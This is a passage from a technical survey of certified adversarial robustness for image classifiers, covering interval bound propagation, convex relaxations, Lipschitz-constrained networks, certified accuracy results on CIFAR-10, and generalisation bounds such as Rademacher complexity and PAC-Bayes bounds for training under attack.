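If the upper bound $\bar L$ is low, the worst-case loss is also low, even under attacks that nobody has invented yet. But $\bar L$ may be far above the true worst case, and training then restricts the network to prevent increases in loss that no perturbation could cause.

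### From margins to a certificate

A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $f_k$. It classifies an image with label $y$ correctly as long as every margin $m_k=f_y-f_k$ is positive. For each margin, the program computes a lower bound $\underline m_k$ that holds for every perturbation within the budget. Cross-entropy equals $\log(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-m_k})$, which rises when any margin shrinks, so a valid upper bound is

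$$\bar L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-\underline m_k}\Big)$$

*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding inequality for every loss that depends only on the margins and never falls when one of them shrinks. Even with exact margin bounds, $\bar L$ can exceed the worst-case loss, because a single perturbation usually can't minimise every margin.

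If every $\underline m_k$ is positive, the same computation certifies that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program finds such a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get the margin bounds. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network. Under an ℓ∞ attack, each input value starts with the interval $[x_i-\varepsilon,\,x_i+\varepsilon]$.

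Suppose the limits entering a layer are $\underline h$ and $\overline h$, and the layer computes $z=Wh+b$. Let $W^+$ contain the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. An output is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and those with negative weights are at their upper limits:

$$\underline z=W^+\underline h+W^-\overline h+b,\qquad \overline z=W^+\overline h+W^-\underline h+b$$

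A ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to both limits. The program repeats these two steps up to the last layer, where it subtracts the weights of class $k$ from those of class $y$ to bound the margin directly.

For a single linear layer, the interval is exact, and its half-width is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as in the closed form for linear classifiers. With more layers, the intervals become too wide. For example, if a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, both hidden units have the interval $[0.9,\,1.1]$, which is correct. IBP then calculates the output's lower limit by subtracting the upper limit of one unit from the lower limit of the other, which gives $0.9-1.1=-0.2$. The upper limit is similarly $+0.2$. But the true output is always 0, because both units have the same value for every $x$ and can't be at opposite ends of their intervals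 at once.

Such errors can build up from layer to layer, but training can reduce them by producing weights that cancel less. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that Mao and colleagues found that IBP training tightens a network's intervals. Restricting the weights in this way lowers accuracy on clean images.

IBP needs only about twice the computation of an ordinary forward pass, and no attack steps. But the original version had to raise ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable. Later work shortened this schedule with special initial weights and an extra penalty.

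### The dual linear relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2018) obtained tighter bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ is between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge0$, the output is $z$, and if $u\le0$, it is 0. If the interval contains zero, Wong and Kolter allow any output $h$ in a triangle around the ReLU's bent line:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

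The relaxed network can produce every output of the real one and some others. Its possible outputs form a convex polytope, and the lowest margin over this polytope is the solution of a linear program. By duality, the program doesn't have to be solved exactly, because any feasible point of the dual gives a valid lower bound. One pass backwards through the network finds such a point:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer, with coefficient $a_j$ on unit $j$.
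2. Replace each unit's output by a line in $z_j$. If the unit switches between on and off and $a_j$ is negative, use the upper edge of the triangle. If $a_j$ is positive, use a line $\alpha z_j$ below the ReLU. Any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid, and Wong and Kolter chose $u/(u-l)$, which makes the line parallel to the upper edge.
3. Substitute the layer's weights to get a linear function of the previous layer, and repeat until the result is a function $c\cdot x+c_0$ of the input.
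4. Subtract $\varepsilon\|c\|_*$, which is the exact worst case for a linear function.

The bound therefore works for any attack norm. In the example above, both ReLUs are always on, so the coefficients cancel and the bound is exactly 0. If $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.3 instead, the lines have slope 0.75. The lower line for one unit is $0.75x$ and the upper line for the other is $0.75(x+0.1)$, so the bound on their difference is −0.075, compared with −0.3 from IBP.

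The tighter bound takes much more computation because the same procedure computes $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, layer by layer. CROWN, a related method, chooses the lower line differently. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid, takes less computation because it uses intervals for the hidden units and the backward pass only for the margins.

Bertsimas and colleagues split the network into convex and concave parts instead of bounding each layer separately. For ℓ1 attacks, they obtain a provable bound by checking the corners of the allowed region (6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image). Their other bound, for general norms, linearises the class scores and gives no certificate, so it is closer to a sensitivity penalty.

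### Why tighter bounds can train worse

A tighter relaxation certifies more images on a fixed, ordinarily trained network, but it is not always better for training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) shows that networks trained with IBP often have higher certified accuracy than those trained with CROWN or DeepZ, which are both tighter relaxations.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) gives the main explanation, attributing the paradox to jumps, kinks and high sensitivity to small weight changes in the training loss, all of which make gradient descent unreliable. In CROWN, for example, a jump can arise because the lower line for a unit that switches is either 0 or $z$, depending on whether $|l|$ or $u$ is larger. With limits close to −1 and 1, a tiny change in the weights can change which line is used, and the lower bound on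 that unit's output then jumps between 0 and −1. IBP's limits change continuously with the weights.

If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should let tighter relaxations do better. The 2024 paper therefore averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, and reports that tight relaxations then become useful for training. Mao and colleagues saw the tightening effect only with IBP-based training, which suggests a complementary explanation. A bound that is loose on an arbitrary network may be quite tight on a network that training has adapted to it.

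### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure IBP training restricts the network too much, so most recent methods combine it with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on a PGD example and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the interval bound. CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same way before computing the loss. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around a PGD example, and TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, stresses the value of losses that can move continuously from the attack's lower bound to the interval upper bound as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

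These methods bring the inner search back. They also lose the guarantee during training, because a mixture of a lower and an upper bound may fall above or below the true worst case. A separate verifier provides the certificate after training. It splits the problem in two at a ReLU that may switch, with the unit on in one half and off in the other. It bounds each half and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image.

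Only a small share of interval loss seems necessary. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as $\alpha$ fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

The newest methods also learn from an adversarially trained teacher network. De Palma's CC-Dist makes the new network's last hidden layer resemble the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and adds the interval loss to the training objective.

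On CIFAR-10, the hybrids clearly improve on plain IBP at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, where AD-CERT certifies 65.08% of test images and IBP certifies 55.99%. At 8/255, AD-CERT's advantage is only about half a point, with 35.84% certified compared with 35.28% for IBP.

Comparisons among the hybrids are less reliable than they look, because each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report only one choice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over each method's settings and compared the best trade-offs. They often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, and they conclude that recent progress is smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. No method was best everywhere, but SABR was generally better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP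 for stronger guarantees.

### Layers that cannot stretch a perturbation

Another approach is to build the bound into the network. If every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, because the constant of a composition is at most the product of its layers' constants. Training then needs neither an attack nor intervals, but it is difficult to keep every layer within the limit while gradient descent changes its weights.

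One solution is to write the weights as a function of free parameters that always gives a valid layer. The Cayley transform starts from any square matrix $V$ and sets

$$A=V-V^\top,\qquad W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$$

Since $A^\top=-A$, we have $u\cdot Au=0$ for every vector $u$. Expanding the squares then gives

$$\|(I+A)u\|_2^2=\|u\|_2^2+\|Au\|_2^2=\|(I-A)u\|_2^2$$

This also shows that $(I-A)u$ is zero only if $u$ is, so $I-A$ is invertible. For any input $x$, let $u=(I-A)^{-1}x$. The two factors of $W$ commute, so $Wx=(I+A)u$, which has the same length as $(I-A)u=x$. The layer therefore preserves every distance, whatever $V$ is.

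For example, if $V$ is zero except for 0.5 in its lower-left corner, then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Gradient descent can change the 0.5 to any other number and the result is still a rotation. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that the transform misses orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions these are the reflections and the half-turn, which the rotation only approaches as the parameter goes to infinity.

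Orthogonal layers also remove much of the looseness in the usual product bound. An orthogonal layer scales every direction equally, so the alignment of directions between successive layers no longer matters, though the activations can still shrink distances.

### The certificate from the margin

Suppose the map from the image to the vector of scores $f$ has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1. The margin $f_y-f_k$ is the inner product of $f$ with a vector that has $+1$ at $y$, $-1$ at $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2$. If $M$ is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, no perturbation shorter than

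$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2}$$

can change the prediction. The usual test budget of 36/255 is about 0.141, so a certificate requires a margin of at least 0.2. One ordinary forward pass provides it, with no verifier.

Replacing every $m_k$ in the cross-entropy with $m_k-\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that can be used for training. This bound has the same form as the exact formula for linear classifiers, with $\sqrt2$ in place of $\|w\|_*$.

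Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions under random noise, also gives ℓ2 certificates, but they hold only with high probability.

### What the constraint costs

Limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself restrict which classes the network can predict, because dividing all its scores by that constant leaves every prediction unchanged. The division does shrink the margins, and the certificates shrink with them.

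*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports a 1-Lipschitz network with under three million parameters that reaches 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but has 0% certified accuracy at 36/255, because its margins are too small. With training settings that favour larger margins, clean accuracy falls to 74% and certified accuracy rises to 64.3%.

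Bounding each layer separately is a stronger restriction than bounding the whole network. The function $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but each of the two weight vectors has length $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which halves the margin. Many Lipschitz networks therefore replace ReLU with activations that preserve length, such as the absolute value.

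Convolutions are also difficult. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign, so it can't blur the image or detect an edge.

*LipNeXt* works within this limit. Its layers shift some channels by one position and then mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. At every update, training multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead of recomputing the matrix from free parameters. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a power series approximate it well, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per pass over the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

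This makes it practical to train much larger networks. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion parameters and report that accuracy was still improving with size. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 rose by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz models. Part of the apparent loss of expressive power therefore came from using networks that were too small. The result doesn't show that the constraint becomes harmless in a large enough network.

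*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to learn large margins on all images. It found that increasing the weight of a loss term that rewards margins did not overcome this limit.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares strong certified results from 2025 and 2026 sources with those of adversarially trained networks. All figures are percentages. BRONet is the network from the block-reflector paper, and the two rows marked "PGD teacher" are De Palma's. The certified figures in those two rows cover the first 500 test images.

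| Attack budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.60 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | PGD teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Vision transformer of Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 | – |
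| ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6 | – | 70.6 |

A model's robustness can be much higher than a verifier can prove. At 2/255, AutoAttack fails against the teachers on 73.26% of images, but the verifier can prove robustness for only 1.2%. For AD-CERT the two figures are 3.3 points apart, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 3.3 points.

At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.48 points higher than CC-Dist's. De Palma's six training runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43% certified accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy.

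The larger ℓ∞ budget favours SortNet, an older architecture whose layers are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. It relies on sorting, and if no input changes by more than ε, no entry of the sorted list does either. Its certified accuracy is close to the PGD teacher's accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is 23 points lower. The transformer is far ahead of both, and its accuracy under attack is 34.6 points higher than SortNet's certified accuracy. Some of this gap comes from the transformer's size and extra training data rather than from certification.

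The ℓ2 result isn't comparable with the ℓ∞ ones, because a perturbation of 2/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, three times the ℓ2 budget in the table. BRONet's certified accuracy falls to 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255 (about 0.42), while the ResNet-18 variant on RobustBench keeps about 68% accuracy under AutoAttack at the slightly larger budget of 0.5. Hu and colleagues report that *LipNeXt* surpasses earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 in both clean and certified accuracy, so BRONet's figures probably aren't the best reported. Generated training images help Lipschitz networks, as they do adversarial training.

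### Certifying the effect of the training data

A certificate for one image does not apply to other images. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses interval methods to bound the ordinary generalisation gap, without attacks on the inputs. It certifies against the replacement of training examples.

The argument uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's losses, the model can't depend much on any single example, and the gap must be small on average. Let $A_S$ be the model that training produces from a set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $\mathrm{stab}(S)$ be the largest change in loss, on any test example, that replacing one example of $S$ can cause. (A less strict version averages over test examples.) Stability on the observed dataset alone isn't enough, because another sample might have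 been much less stable. The bound therefore also considers other datasets, with a discount for those that differ more from $S$:

$$B_b(S)=\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{stab}(S')\,e^{-b\,d(S,S')}$$

Here $d$ counts the examples that differ, and $b>0$ sets the discount. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-q$ over the observed sample $S$,

$$\mathbb E\big[R(A)-\hat R(A)\big]\ \le\ B_b(S)\,\exp\Big(b\sqrt{\tfrac n2\log\tfrac1q}+\tfrac{nb^2}{8}\Big)$$

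where $R-\hat R$ is the ordinary gap and the expectation is over training sets of size $n$. The proof works because replacing one example changes $\log B_b$ by at most $b$, so its value on one sample is unlikely to be far below its average. With $b=1/\sqrt n$ and $q=0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every $n$.

The theorem needs no convex, smooth or globally Lipschitz loss. It does assume that:

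- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- Random choices in training, such as the initial weights, don't depend on the data.
- $b$ and $q$ are fixed before anyone sees the sample.
- $B_b(S)$ is finite. To guarantee this, the program must find finite limits on the loss that hold for the models from every possible training set.

A method called abstract gradient training computes the bound by keeping an interval for every weight. After each update, the interval contains every value the weight could have if up to $k$ training examples had been different. IBP then passes a test example through the network with these weight intervals and obtains a range of possible losses. The width of this range bounds the stability. One run with $k=n$ is enough for a valid bound, and further runs with smaller $k$ tighten it.

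Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, helps keep the intervals finite. In one synthetic experiment, training took 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping limit of 0.1. With plain gradient steps, no weight can move by more than $200\times0.05\times0.1=1$, whatever the data.

The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the stability of datasets $k$ replacements away is at most proportional to $(k+1)/n$. Under classical stability assumptions, it shrinks as $1/n$. Intervals that are too wide can prevent the bound from achieving either rate, but it remains valid.

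Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on synthetic data, on small networks for MNIST, and on classifiers that use features from larger image and language models. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that had valid proofs. The bounds were looser for networks with more layers, and long training can make them too loose to be useful.

The guarantee applies to the average over training sets, not to a particular trained model. An appendix bounds the gap for a particular model, but the main term is the certified loss width times $\sqrt n$. The width comes from the run in which all the data may change, so there is no reason to expect it to shrink with more data. The version of the main bound that averages over test examples can use a separate validation set, but that set alone would allow a simpler estimate of the trained model's loss on new data.

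In principle the theorem could also cover the robust generalisation gap, because its loss could be the worst-case loss over input perturbations. The program would then need intervals for the inputs and the weights at the same time, which would loosen the bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker don't attempt this.

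## How does the robust generalisation gap depend on the norm, the dimension and the depth?

The robust generalisation gap of a deep network can be large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. Under attack, the network classified about 96% of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. The gap without attacks is much smaller.

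Later training methods, from 2020 and 2021, narrowed the robust gap by 29 points. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports their accuracy under attack as about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. Of the 29 points, 16 came from lower accuracy on the training images, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a more robust network.

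### Rademacher complexity

Most of the theory about this gap uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of functions can fit noise. Give each of the $n$ training examples $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then look for the function in the class $\mathcal H$ whose values correlate best with the signs. The complexity is the average of this best correlation over all choices of signs:

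$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big]$$

If the class contains only one function, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If the functions can take any combination of values between 0 and 1 on the sample, the best one is 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the complexity is 1/2.

For robust generalisation, $\mathcal H$ is the class of worst-case losses, with one function for each setting of the weights $\theta$. Suppose these losses are always between 0 and $C$. Then with probability at least $1-q$ over the sample, every $\theta$ satisfies

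$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)\ \le\ \hat R_\varepsilon(\theta)+2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/q)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples, $C=1$ and $q=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity $\mathfrak R$. For a class that can fit any signs, $2\,\mathfrak R$ is 1, so the bound is trivial.

The inequality holds for every $\theta$ at once, so it is valid for whichever model training selects but does not account for any tendency of training to select models that generalise well. Yin and colleagues point out that the complexity is also, up to constants, a lower bound on the largest gap in the class. A high complexity therefore means that some model in the class generalises badly, though not necessarily the trained one.

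### The extra term for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the attack lowers every margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If the loss has slope at most $\Lambda$ in the margin, the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most $\Lambda$ times that of the worst-case margins. When the weights must satisfy $\|w\|_s\le W$, the complexity of the worst-case margins is

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_s\le W}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_i(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\bar\sigma\Big)\Big],\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$$

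Without the attack, only the sum over $i$ would remain, giving the clean complexity. The attack shifts all the margins equally, so its contribution depends only on the average sign $\bar\sigma$. The second term is largest at $w=0$ when $\bar\sigma$ is positive, and at the $w$ with the largest dual norm when $\bar\sigma$ is negative. On average, $\max(0,-\bar\sigma)$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the attack adds at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ times the largest dual norm in the class.

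Under an ℓ∞ attack, for example, the dual norm is ℓ1. A weight vector of Euclidean length $W$ has the largest ℓ1 norm when all $d$ entries have size $W/\sqrt d$, which add up to $W\sqrt d$. For general exponents, the extra term is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\big(1,\ d^{\,1-1/p-1/s}\big)$$

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, proved this for every attack norm and weight norm. They also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that the complexity under attack is at least the clean complexity and at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the extra term. Yin and colleagues had earlier proved bounds for the ℓ∞ attack, with a constant of 1 in place of 1/2 and an unspecified constant in the lower bound.

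The table gives the factor $\max(1,d^{1-1/p-1/s})$ for CIFAR-10 images, where $d=3{,}072$.

| Attack norm | Limit on ℓ1 norm of weights | Limit on ℓ2 norm | Limit on ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dimension has no effect as long as $s$ is at most the exponent of the dual norm. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the regulariser to suit the attack. Against ℓ∞ attacks, only an ℓ1 constraint avoids the dimension factor.

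### How much difference does the norm make?

With 50,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the extra term is $0.00007\,W$ under an ℓ1 limit and $0.0039\,W$ under an ℓ2 limit. The ℓ1 term is 55 times smaller for the same $W$, but that $W$ also allows far fewer classifiers under ℓ1. The earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 has an ℓ1 norm of 30.7 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.55. If each limit is just large enough to allow this classifier, both extra terms are 0.0022. With limits set this way, the ℓ1 term is the full 55 times smaller only for a classifier with a single nonzero weight, because its two norms are equal. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps if a classifier with only a few large weights can do the task.

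Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on only 1,000 MNIST images to make the gap easier to see. Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the robust generalisation error, and the gap grew with the input dimension, as the theory predicts.

The factor of $\sqrt d$ matters less for images than it looks, because the clean complexity also grows with the dimension. Under an ℓ2 limit, the clean term is at most $W/\sqrt n$ times the root mean square length of the inputs. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, that length is $0.5\sqrt d\approx28$ and the clean term is at most $0.124\,W$. The attack adds $0.0039\,W$, or about 3% of that. The factor would matter more for inputs whose length stays fixed as features are added.

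The attack probably has a greater effect through the margins. The ramp loss, a common choice, falls linearly from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of $\gamma$, so its slope has magnitude $1/\gamma$. Since the attack lowers every margin, keeping the training loss low requires a smaller $\gamma$, which increases the factor $1/\gamma$ that multiplies the whole complexity term.

Schmidt and colleagues, as Yin and colleagues recount, gave stronger evidence that dimension matters than an upper bound can. They studied two classes drawn from separate spherical Gaussian distributions. Ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples for this problem, whatever the dimension $d$, but robust learning needs a number proportional to $\sqrt d$. The result applies only to this problem, so dimension may not have the same effect with images.

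### Why deep networks are harder

One can bound the complexity of an ordinary deep network layer by layer. The training inputs are fixed, so fixing the first layers also fixes the features that enter the next layer. One can then treat that layer almost as a linear model on a known sample, and repeat the argument.

This argument fails with the inner maximum because the worst perturbation of an image depends on the weights of every layer. Changing the last layer can change which perturbed image enters the first. The worst input for the first two layers on their own is generally not the worst for the whole network, so a bound for a two-layer network under attack doesn't extend directly to three layers.

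Yin and colleagues nevertheless proved a lower bound for networks of any depth under ℓ∞ attacks. If the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most $r$, the complexity is at least a constant times

$$r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big)$$

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values. The paper contrasts the $\sqrt d$ in the attack term with an ordinary bound that depends on the dimension only logarithmically. But for images $\|X\|_F/n$ also grows as $\sqrt d$, so the attack term is again smaller than the clean term, at about 6% of it with the pixel values assumed above.

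### Surrogate losses

Replacing the worst-case loss with a simpler upper bound avoids the inner maximum. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, move the maximum inside the network, so that it is taken separately at each layer. Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem that bounds the worst-case loss of a network with one hidden layer. With an ℓ1 limit on the first layer's weights, their generalisation bound depends on the input dimension only through a logarithm and the norm of the data.

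These results bound the robust risk, because the surrogate is never below the true worst-case loss. However, they don't bound the robust generalisation gap, because the surrogate's average on the training data may be far above the empirical robust risk. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that the looseness of Khim and Loh's surrogate grows exponentially with depth. This looseness matters less if training minimises the surrogate itself, as in certified training, because the bound then applies to the quantity that training has made small.

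Others have used the loss under a one-step gradient attack as the surrogate. This loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a guarantee for it covers only that attack.

### Covering numbers

A covering number counts how many functions are needed to approximate every function in a class to a given accuracy. The fewer functions needed, the lower the Rademacher complexity. Building such a cover for networks under attack requires comparing the worst-case losses of two similar networks, even though each has its own worst input.

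An elementary inequality solves this. For any two functions $a$ and $b$ on the same set,

$$\Big|\max_{x'}a(x')-\max_{x'}b(x')\Big|\ \le\ \max_{x'}\big|a(x')-b(x')\big|$$

Suppose $a$ has the higher maximum. At the point where $a$ reaches it, $b$ is no higher than its own maximum, so the two maxima differ by at most the difference between $a$ and $b$ at that point. This holds wherever the point lies within the budget.

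Xiao and colleagues use such shared points, which they call intermediate adversarial examples, to compare networks without a formula for the attack. The points change with the pair of networks, so they also needed a new version of the layer-by-layer argument. For a fully connected network of depth $l$ and width $h$, with inputs of norm at most $B$ and layers whose Frobenius norms (the square roots of the sums of squared weights) are at most $M_1,\dots,M_l$, they obtain a complexity of order

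$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\ \prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}$$

They describe this as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks.

Mustafa and colleagues instead replace the set of allowed perturbations with a finite grid, fine enough that the loss barely changes between neighbouring points, and treat each pairing of a training image with a grid point as a separate data point. This removes the maximum from the functions they have to cover, so they can use any covering bound for the ordinary model. The loss must be Lipschitz in the perturbation, which is true for most attacks.

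A grid with eight points for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values would give $8^{3072}$ perturbed copies of the image. But for many models the complexity grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of examples. The logarithm of $8^{3072}$ is about 6,400 and its square root is 80, about 1.4 times $\sqrt d$. Linear classifiers don't need the grid, because there is an exact formula for the attack. This factor is therefore unnecessary for them, and the bounds of Yin and Awasthi are better in that respect.

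The grid method also covers attacks that don't add a small perturbation, such as rotating or shearing an image. Such a linear transformation has only four parameters, so its grid is much smaller. The method's bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes $K$, whereas the linear bound of Yin and colleagues grows as $K\sqrt K$, which is about 32 for ten classes.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

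PAC-Bayes bounds measure a trained network's complexity by how much Gaussian noise can be added to every weight without changing the scores much. If noise of a certain size usually has little effect, the exact weights aren't important, and the network can't have stored much detail about its training set.

More precisely, let $Q$ be the distribution of the noisy weights and $P$ a distribution chosen without looking at the data. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ at every possible input. Then with probability at least $1-q$ over the sample, the test error is at most the share of training images with margin $\gamma$ or less, plus

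$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(6n/q)}{n-1}}$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Less noise makes $Q$ more concentrated and the divergence larger. The other layers can amplify noise in one layer by up to the product of their spectral norms, so a network with large spectral norms tolerates less noise.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, extended this argument to networks under three specific gradient attacks. The difficulty is that noise in the weights also changes the attack. A one-step ℓ2 attack moves the image by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient, and where the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse that direction. They therefore assume smooth activations and a gradient whose length is at least $\kappa$ everywhere. The bound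 for the one-step attack contains the factor

$$1+\frac\varepsilon\kappa\Big(\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^l\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2$$

With five layers of spectral norm 1, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.01$, this factor is 251. Farnia and colleagues report that their experiments supported the lower limit on the gradient. But the cross-entropy gradient becomes very small when a network is confident and correct, so $\kappa$ may have to be tiny.

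A 2023 bound removed both the factor and the lower limit. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set it beside the earlier ones. For a ReLU network and the true worst case, it is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\ \prod_j\|W_j\|_2^2\ \sum_j r_j}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad r_j=\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2}$$

apart from a small term for the failure probability. Here $r_j$ is the stable rank of layer $j$, which is 1 if the layer stretches inputs in only one direction and higher if it stretches many directions by similar amounts. The only difference from the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound is that $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$. Jin and colleagues also let the noise in different weights be correlated, and derived from the resulting bound a training penalty that they report improves robustness.

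The table compares the bounds for networks. All of them shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and all are divided by the margin $\gamma$ when used for classification.

| Bound | Loss and main assumptions | Budget | Width | Depth and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Surrogate; one hidden layer; ℓ∞ attack; ℓ1 limit on first layer | $\varepsilon$ | $\log h$ | Norms of the two layers |
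| Xiao and colleagues | Worst case; limits on Frobenius norms | $B+\varepsilon$ | $h$ | $\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod M_j$ |
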